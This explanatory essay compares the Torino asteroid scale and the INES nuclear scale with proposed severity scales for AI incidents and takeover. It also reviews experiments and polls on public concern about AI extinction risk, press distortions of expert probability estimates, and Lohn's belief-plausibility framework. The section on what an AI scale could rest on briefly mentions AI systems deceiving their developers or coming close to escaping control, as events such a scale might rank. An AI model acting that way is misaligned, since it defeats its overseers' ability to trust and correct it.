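In the original Torino scale for asteroids, levels 2 to 4 were labeled "meriting concern". Richard Binzel, the MIT professor who created the scale, said critics had found that it was scaring people, "the opposite of what was intended". Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's work on near-Earth objects, said in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised* that it hurt the agency's credibility when the public saw it predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

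The revised label for the same levels is "meriting attention by astronomers". The new descriptions also explain that further observations will probably bring the object down to level 0. MIT announced the change in April 2005, though a book chapter had published the new wording the previous autumn. The calculations did not change, according to MIT News. Astronomers had also debated keeping possible collisions secret, but the working group chose full openness.

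In December 2004, the asteroid Apophis reached level 4 on the Torino scale, still the highest rating any asteroid has received. Its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2029 peaked at 2.7%. Within days, astronomers found older images of Apophis that let them rule out an impact that year.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Twenty years later, 2024 YR4 reached level 3, the only asteroid so far to do so (Devogèle, Hainaut and colleagues, 2025, *Rapid-response characterization of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). A survey telescope in Chile discovered it on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It is about 60 m across, large enough to cause severe local damage, and could have hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

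Borzych (2025) reconstructed the events for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. The table combines that account with NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date | NASA's estimated chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| December 27, 2024 | About 0.05% | 0 |
| December 29 | Below 1% | 1 |
| January 27, 2025 | 1% | 3 |
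| February 18 | 3.1% (the peak) | 3 |
| February 19 | 1.5% | 3 |
| February 20 | 0.28% | Below 3 |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0 |

The European Space Agency's (ESA) estimate of the impact risk peaked at 2.8% and later fell to 0.001%, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). The estimate from a third center, NEODyS in Italy, peaked at 2.3%. The three centers use the same observations but weight them differently.

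Journalists often asked why the estimated chance of impact kept changing. Astronomers know an asteroid's path only approximately, so they calculate the region where it could be on a given date. Suppose this region is a strip 1 million km long, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along it. Earth is about 12,756 km wide, so if Earth is within the strip, the chance of impact is 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 km and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%. If later observations shorten the strip so that Earth is outside it, the chance drops to zero. The real calculation is more complicated because some positions are more likely than others.

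ESA (2025) gave this explanation, without the arithmetic, on the day of the peak. Detlef Koschny, who chairs an international group that plans space missions against asteroids, told Scientific American that the chance of impact grows until the uncertain area no longer includes Earth. The magazine compared the asteroid to a bullet flying toward a paper target. As the bullet gets closer, the predicted impact area shrinks toward the center and the bull's-eye takes up more of it.

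The explanation is correct, but a listener could wrongly conclude that a rising figure is never a reason to worry. The chance would also rise for an asteroid that was going to hit. If astronomers' estimates are well calibrated, about 97 in 100 asteroids given a 3% chance of impact will miss, so the later fall to zero is no evidence that the 3.1% was a mistake.

The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon also rose, from about 1% to 4.3%, as the danger to Earth disappeared. NASA (2026) then ruled out a lunar impact using new images taken by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026.

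### How the agencies handled the numbers

On January 21, NASA put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at about 0.5%, while ESA put it at 0.99%. If ESA alone had passed 1%, the two agencies would have published different Torino levels for the same asteroid. This had already happened just after the discovery, when the European centers rated it level 1 and NASA rated it 0. *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by the NASA analyst who calculated the asteroid's orbit, describes how the three centers then compared data and methods. They agreed to accept small differences but to cross 1% at the same time, which they did on January 27.

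Crossing 1% also led the International Asteroid Warning Network to send the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise, on January 29. Space agencies could have started planning a deflection mission, since the guidelines call for this when an object is more than 50 m wide and has more than a 1% chance of impact within 50 years. They chose to wait for the remaining observations. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, credit the drop in the estimate to observations from the second half of February, most of them made with some of the largest ground-based telescopes.

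ESA advised its partners to point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. NASA said little at first to avoid dramatizing a risk that would probably disappear, and it did not publish a map of places the asteroid might hit. An amateur scientist posted a fairly accurate map online, but a newspaper redrew it to include several more countries, and smaller papers copied the error.

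Borzych judges the public messaging generally successful and most of the coverage factual. However, NASA commissioned this review of its own work, and the review relied on interviews, emails and news reports. It didn't measure whether readers understood the risk.

### Rating nuclear events, including near misses

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events that have already happened, so it doesn't include likelihood. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990, according to the IAEA's *INES User's Manual* (2009). It runs from 0, for events with no safety significance, to 7, for a major accident. Each step is roughly ten times as severe as the one below, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's page *The International Nuclear Event Scale*. A level 7 accident should be about 1,000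 times as severe as one at level 4.

Officials consider three kinds of effect:

- **People and the environment:** radiation doses, and unplanned releases of radioactive material.
- **Barriers and control:** high radiation or contamination that stays inside a major facility.
- **Defense in depth:** failures in the layers of protection that are supposed to prevent an accident, even if nobody was harmed.

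A nuclear event gets the highest level it reaches under any of the three criteria. In 1989, a fire at the Vandellòs nuclear power station in Spain disabled several safety systems. No radiation escaped, but the event is rated 3, just below the levels that count as accidents. A scale of actual harm would have given the fire its lowest rating for public health, as such scales do for most break-ins by AI agents.

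On the nuclear scale, safety failures without a release of radioactive material can't go above level 3. This way the scale can record near misses without ranking them beside disasters, as the older CSET scale for AI incidents could. The disadvantage is that a reactor that came within minutes of a meltdown gets no more than a 3.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima at the same level

Only two accidents have reached level 7. At Chernobyl in 1986, a significant fraction of a reactor's radioactive contents escaped, with what the IAEA describes as widespread effects on health and the environment. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan released about a tenth as much radioactive material, and far fewer people died from radiation.

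Critics object that Chernobyl and Fukushima should not both be rated 7, the top of the scale. If each level stands for a tenfold increase in severity, Chernobyl belongs one level higher. People who heard in 2011 that Fukushima was "level 7" could easily have assumed that it was as bad as Chernobyl. The shared rating works for organizing a response, because the top level then only has to identify accidents with widespread consequences, and both had them. It is harder to defend in a scale whose main purpose is to inform the public.

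Fukushima's rating also rose publicly, from 5 to 7, a month after the accident began, when Japanese authorities treated the releases from three reactors as one event. The AI scales have a similar problem with diffuse harms.

According to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*, the country where an accident happens rates it, at first provisionally. This is another weakness, because a government that both regulates and promotes nuclear power may have a reason to prefer a low number. Many events also have no published rating.

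### What an AI scale could rest on

| | Torino | INES | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the rating | Observed positions and the physics of orbits | Radiation doses, releases and failed safety systems | Deaths and losses for past incidents, but mostly judgment for future catastrophes |
| Who decides | Three centers that compare their results | The country concerned, using a shared manual | No body that governments have agreed on |
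| Record of use | Since 1999, with three asteroids above level 1 | Since 1990, with two accidents at level 7 | Several competing scales, most only a few years old |

A Torino scale for AI takeover would lack the physical model that the asteroid scale relies on. The three asteroid centers' peak estimates of impact probability ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%, while the two camps in the 2023 project on AI risk ended with estimates that still differed by more than a hundredfold. A few nights of observation with a large telescope can settle whether an asteroid will hit Earth, but no comparable observation exists for AI takeover.

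Astronomers can also check their alarms against a base rate. Farnocchia notes that an asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 hits Earth about once every 5,000 years, so an alarm giving a 1% chance of impact should come once every 50 years. This is because there should be about 100 such alarms for every impact. If they came every month, something would be wrong with the calculations. Nobody can run this check on a 10% forecast of AI takeover.

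In 2018, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger proposed a color-coded scale for global catastrophes, inspired by the Torino scale. Its six colors are based mainly on the probability of each catastrophe over the next century. They rated AI red and asteroids green. The colors are easy to understand, but AI's color depends on a probability that forecasters disagree about, and a single color hides that disagreement.

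INES is a more realistic model, at least for incidents. Investigators can count victims and find out which safeguards failed without estimating the chance of a takeover. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels for loss of control and the near-miss criterion in Gomez and colleagues' escalation procedure already resemble the defense-in-depth part of INES.

The tenfold steps would be harder to copy in an AI scale. Radiation doses and releases have units, but no one has agreed on a unit for how badly an AI system deceived its developer or how close it came to escaping control. An AI scale could still rank such events.

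A public severity scale for AI incidents would need someone to assign the ratings. California and the EU will receive incident reports from AI companies, but neither has a public severity scale comparable to INES. A company rating its own incidents would have the same conflict of interest as a government rating its own nuclear accident, and would have no internationally agreed manual to follow.

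## Experiments on how warnings about AI change public concern

A public severity scale with a level for AI takeover would raise the prospect of human extinction with people who may worry more about scams and lost jobs. Critics such as Hanna and Bender think people already talk about extinction too much, because it draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

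The critics could be right that warnings about extinction make ordinary people worry less about present harms, or lead institutions to spend less time and money on them. Almost all the experimental evidence is about ordinary people.

### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 US participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the US.

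Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

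Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. They later realized that this question might mix up likelihood and impact. In the second experiment, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

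The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-values account for the 69 hypotheses tested. Without an adjustment, about three of those would look significant by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
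| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, though only one of the increases is statistically significant. The ratings should have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people from those harms.

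The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that only just missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment was better able to detect such a drop, because it had more participants and each rated every statement rather than one per category. It found a slight rise. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of up to 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible.

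The headlines also had only a small effect on fear of extinction itself. A change of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. Part of that change could come from reading anything about AI, because the control group read nothing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which tested arguments about AI safety on experts, addressed this problem by giving its comparison group a news article about AI that doesn't mention existential risk.

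Whatever people had read, they thought that present harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among the most pressing concerns. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". That goes a little beyond the three main questions, which asked about likelihood and impact, not worry. Someone can be quite sure that AI will produce biased decisions and still worry more about extinction.

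The impact ratings are weak evidence of how severe people think extinction would be. Participants gave existential risks about the same impact as present harms, and about the same as benefits, yet few people can really believe that the end of humanity would matter no more than biased software. Participants were rating how "significant" an outcome would be, which is not quite how bad, and a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room above a harm that already seems serious.

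### Distraction in newsrooms and governments

The critics' more serious charge is about choices that require giving something up, such as those made by an editor with space for one AI story, a ministry with a fixed research budget, or a parliament with time for one AI bill. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't test this charge because a person who reads five headlines in a survey doesn't have to give anything up.

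*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

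The experiments also didn't test repeated exposure. They measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, while the critics object to years of coverage. By 2024 there had also been more than a year of public argument about ChatGPT, so many people in the control group had presumably already heard warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

Researchers could test whether warnings of extinction distract institutions from present harms by counting newspaper articles, grants and parliamentary hearings on a harm such as discrimination by AI, before and after the warnings of May 2023. The result might be ambiguous, because interest in AI has grown so much that discrimination could get more attention than before but a smaller share of the total.

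Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once made the distraction argument but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He doesn't think the fear about policy has come true either. In his view, people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since the 2023 US executive order on AI, even though they are generally unwilling to cooperate. This is one observer's judgment, but he had no obvious reason to want that conclusion.

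### Messages meant to mobilize people

Even if extinction warnings don't crowd out other worries, they may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They openly want the public to demand AI regulation, including protection against catastrophic risks, and were looking for the messages that would best mobilize people to do so.

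An October 2025 survey of 1,063 people in the US compared 18 messages written by the researchers, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and weakest reasons to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

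At that rate, each message appeared about 3,500 times. Suppose participants picked one message as the strongest 1,200 times and as the weakest 500 times. On a simple count, its score is (1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500, or +0.2. A score of zero means people picked the message as strongest and weakest equally often.

Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Messages about weapons did modestly well. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

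This method forces people to choose, which helps to separate messages that everyone would otherwise rate highly. But the scores are only relative. Each question produces one strongest and one weakest message, so the scores of all 18 must average zero and some theme has to come last, even if all six would get people to sign. The study also didn't require anyone to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cast some doubt on the top result, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

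Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction messages fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own experience. They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. A simpler explanation is that people find extinction less likely than losing a job, and this would also fit the ratings that Hoes and Gilardi collected.

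Their strategy is to campaign first on jobs and children, then use the public pressure to win general rules that could also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability. They concede that the campaign might win only age limits for chatbots. Public concern would then have risen without much effect on the largest harms.

### One victim or many

Campaigners also have to choose between telling a story and giving statistics. Tabi Ward studied this for an honours thesis, which *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes. The 1,794 participants came from the US, the UK and Australia. Each read one short passage about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Half the passages followed a single victim, and the others used statistics to describe the scope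 of the same problem.

Every story increased concern, and those about one victim increased it more than the others did. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but tiny, at 0.06 points on the scale of concern. Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid. Vividness statistically accounts for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points, and a feeling of control over the risk accounts for almost none. Because the experiment varied the victim and not the vividness, some other feature of the stories could be responsible.

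The difference is so small that the choice between a story and a statistic seems to matter little, though it might matter to a campaign that reaches millions or to anyone who worries about which stories get told. Extinction has no past victims to describe, so the most compelling story in the study described an invented victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only story that did not come from a news report.

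### Concern and accuracy

All these studies measure concern, but a message can raise concern while making beliefs less accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm affects 1 in 10,000 chatbot users a year and readers think it affects 1 in 50,000, which is too low by a factor of five. A dry report that moves their guess to 1 in 8,000 brings them close to the truth. A harrowing story that moves it to 1 in 100 makes it too high by a factor of 100. The story would probably still look more successful in a survey of concern.

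Trippenbach and colleagues come close to recommending this. They say that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so stories of teenagers who died by suicide after conversations with chatbots can make such deaths seem more common than they may be. They treat this as a reason to use vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". The summary of Ward's thesis is more careful. It does not say whether more concern is good, and it mentions that the television series *Chernobyl* may have raised concern about nuclear power too much.

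None of the studies measured whether people's beliefs about AI became more accurate. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about belief in falsehoods, but these were unrelated to AI, so the answers can only show whether alarming headlines make people more gullible in general.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions. Before and after the event, the survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times.

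| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Average confidence in that answer (1 to 5) | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |

People who had heard little about the subject changed most. Their average probability estimate rose by 12 percentage points and their confidence by 0.8. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. All the groups had started with similar estimates, but afterward the people who knew least tended to give the highest.

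Kestin and Soares interpret the added confidence as a sense of greater clarity. But an hour with a persuasive speaker may just have made newcomers surer about a question that still divided forecasters after months of debate. Nobody knows the correct probability, so the survey can't show which interpretation is right. It also had no control group, and the people surveyed had chosen to attend.

Researchers can't easily measure how accurate readers' beliefs about the risk of AI takeover are, because there is no known correct answer, but they can more easily test whether readers understand what they have read. They could ask which steps of the argument people have already observed, how far apart the expert estimates are, or whether a quoted figure covers one year or a century. Studies of how people interpret probability words come closer to testing this understanding than any of the experiments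 above.

### What the public fears

In 2026 polls, the share of Americans who fear extinction was 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41% in a YouGov survey, and 27% in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions.

| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
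| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| YouGov | Concern that "a technology", not only AI, will cause the end of the human race | 14% very concerned, 26% somewhat (41% before rounding) |
| Jain, May and June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% say it is likely |

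"Concern" mixes severity with likelihood. A person who gives extinction a 1 in 1,000 chance can still be very concerned about it because the outcome would be terrible. The words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree. Jain's question is only about likelihood, and it produced the lowest figure. Even that figure is high compared with the views of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, researchers gave a median probability of 5% and an average of 16.2% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

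Fear of extinction also doesn't make AI a political priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline's claim that the others "don't care" is unfair to anyone who cares about AI but put health care and prices first. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on a Chapman University survey in which people feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change. These results can both be true because the Chapman respondents were asked about their fears, while the voters in Jain's poll had to choose their top two issues.

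People are still more concerned about present harms than about human extinction. In the YouGov survey of technology in general, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, about twice as many as feared the end of the human race. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) found that 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. *What's scaring people about AI?* by Travis M. compared 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

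Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, and 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) asked about the next 10 years, and 79% said fewer, up from 73% in 2025. Pew also asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel, and those answers have hardly changed since 2023. About half of Americans are more concerned than excited, compared with 37% in 2021.

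Political differences may be growing. YouGov reports in *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% now. However, Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to protecting workers, keeping AI under human control and promoting innovation. They differ more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. About eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control, so most people evidently want both.

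The public and the experts both worry about people who use AI to do harm. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about such people and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The most common worry among the Delphi experts was weapons and cyberattacks, which are also mostly harms that people do with AI. Unemployment, however, was not among the experts' five most common worries.

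## How to state the chance of an AI catastrophe

Most people get expert estimates of AI risk from a press release or a news story, and the wording often differs from that of the original paper.

### The 10% figures in the press

In a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn that these percentages summarize expert beliefs, not measured frequencies, and should not be read as a combined chance of catastrophe.

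MIT Sloan's June 3 press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), kept the second warning and presented the figures as expert judgments, but omitted the first warning. The University of Queensland, the other institution behind the study, published *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) two days later. Burnham's article for managers, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, came next, followed by news coverage such as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) and a long piece on the trade site PPC Land.

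| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland | "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI" | Separate figures for 18 risks became one figure for AI as a whole |
| Burnham | "the potential for more than 1 million deaths" | Actual deaths became potential deaths |
| Axios | "mass harm that could kill millions" | The opening sentence left out the financial route to a catastrophe |
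| PPC Land | "calibrated expert beliefs" | Untested estimates became tested ones |

The Queensland sentence is literally true, but many readers will take "at least 10%" to mean roughly 10%, which is less than half the 21.5% minimum that follows from the published figures. The university also described the scenario as one in which "no action is taken", but the experts had to assume that existing safety practices would continue and no new ones would be added.

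Burnham's definition includes outcomes with only the "potential" for a million deaths, such as near misses. A 21% chance of such an outcome is therefore much less alarming than a 21% chance of the deaths themselves. International Business Times repeated this definition.

Axios gave the full definition further down, including the $100 billion in losses. But its opening sentence gives a one-in-five chance of AI "gaining" dangerous capabilities. The experts' figure was for a catastrophe resulting from such capabilities, and many of them would presumably put the chance of AI gaining the capabilities much higher.

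PPC Land contrasted the figures with actuarial tables based on observed events, so its writer seems to have understood the difference but picked the wrong word.

Statements of the chance also often leave out the period it covers. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher said AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, put "within next decade" in the headline, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no period. The period matters because a 10% chance is about 1% a year over a decade but about 0.1% a year over a century.

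### What people can check

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If she gives each of 200 companies a 10% chance of losing money to voice-cloning fraud next year, about 20 of them should lose money to it. If the frauds are unrelated, a count of 5 or 50 would show that her estimates are wrong.

We can't calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe from a count of past ones. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance at 1% every five years and another puts it at 10%. It would take almost 160 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favor the 1% estimate by 20 to 1.

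Shorter-range forecasts by the same people are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and neither group's individual members beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to quote a group's median rather than its most striking forecast.

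Accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so it didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, as the institute had hoped it would.

Forecasts of events that are closer to a catastrophe may be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 whose questions specify the event, the date and, in many cases, how fast AI progresses. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

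| Event | Date | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds | By 2030 | 50% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI (nearly $21 billion in 2025) | In 2028 | $35 billion if progress is slow, $50 billion if rapid |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
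| The same catastrophe | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The first two forecasts can be checked within a few years. Large errors in them would be a reason to doubt the forecasters' understanding of how AI affects the world, but accuracy would not prove that the catastrophe forecasts are right.

Exact wording matters even for these questions. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government used export controls to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided that this did not count as restricting a release, because the models had already been released. Nobody could have settled a question that only asked whether a government would "crack down on AI".

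The survey also casts some doubt on the Delphi figures. Its experts gave a 62% chance that an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage would ever happen, and a one-in-four chance that, if it did, it would come by 2031. Together, these estimates imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities alone would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even though their threshold was 1 million deaths rather than 50.

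Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi definition also covers damage to democracy and rights, and that some experts added up losses from many separate events. The type of average also matters, because the institute reports medians, whereas Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% and the mean is 9.9%. The phrase "experts estimate" alone could refer to either figure.

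### Belief, plausibility and probability

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, often human extinction. A percentage doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for CSET, proposes giving two more numbers alongside it.

Lohn explains the idea with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

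| Question | How to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the evidence support a star? (belief) | Count only the known star | 1/6, or 17% |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | Assume the unseen sides are like the seen ones | 1/3, or 33% |
| How far is a star still possible? (plausibility) | Count every side that is not known to be blank | 4/6, or 67% |

The roll is random, but most of the gap between 17% and 67% comes from not knowing what is on the die's other three sides. If you could see them, all the answers would be the same.

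An expert's view of an AI catastrophe can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to 1:

[evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against, ignorance].

For the die, the three numbers are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn calculates probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, which leaves out the third number, ignorance.

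Unlike probabilities, the degrees of belief that a claim is true and that it is false can add up to less than 1. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, her testimony supports his guilt to a degree of 0.8. The other 0.2 is the chance that her testimony is unreliable, which isn't evidence that he is innocent.

In the 2023 project that brought together skeptics and people concerned about AI risk, the concerned group started with a median estimate of 25%. Lohn shows that one expert's 25% could stand for very different views:

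| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 25% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |
| What the expert means | "I know what I need to know, and the evidence is 3 to 1 against a catastrophe." | "I know almost nothing, and the little evidence I have is 3 to 1 against a catastrophe." |

The two camps could even have had the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.0005. A skeptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] arrives at a probability of 0.1%, while a concerned expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] arrives at 25%. They would disagree only about how strong the case against a catastrophe is and how much is unknown. Lohn doubts that this describes the real camps, whose arguments suggest that they also differed in belief, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

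The 25% probability for both views in the table depends on Lohn's formula. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would instead give 25% for the first view and about 50% for the second. For the die, that method gives 42% instead of 33%. Turning ignorance into a probability always takes an assumption, and different assumptions can give very different results.

### Doubting and combining experts

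The three numbers also make it possible to show distrust of an expert. Take an expert who claims to have no ignorance and gives [0.2, 0.8, 0]. An analyst who considers the expert only 30% reliable multiplies the first two numbers by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance:

[0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3] = [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

Belief falls from 20% to 6%, and plausibility rises from 20% to 76%. Lohn's formula still gives a probability of 20%, since 0.06 ÷ 0.30 = 0.2. The discount therefore accounts for an expert's lack of knowledge but not for exaggeration. The analyst also has to choose the 30% weight, which may be as much of a guess as the original estimate.

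Combining experts' views is harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so combining their views raises the belief to 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If the remainder is evidence against a catastrophe, the combined belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

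The same two answers can thus produce a belief of 3% or 32%. Both calculations also assume that the experts have separate evidence, but specialists in AI risk have often read the same papers. Lohn offers another method for experts who share evidence and calls the variety of methods and results an important shortcoming.

### Why a decision needs one probability

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief to be updated on evidence, reasonably reply to this proposal that someone who has to act needs a single probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion. On expected cost, it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. An official who hears that the belief is 0.1% and the plausibility 99.7% still doesn't know whether to buy it, because it is worth buying at the second figure but not at the first. To decide, she has to settle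 on a number between them and use it as a probability.

The strength of the evidence behind the 25% still affects what she should do first. If the evidence is solid, another study would probably change little, so she has little reason to wait for one. If there is almost no evidence, one good study might move the figure to 2% or 80%, so research could be worth paying for before she commits the money. A Bayesian can express this difference too, by stating how far new evidence is likely to move the estimate.

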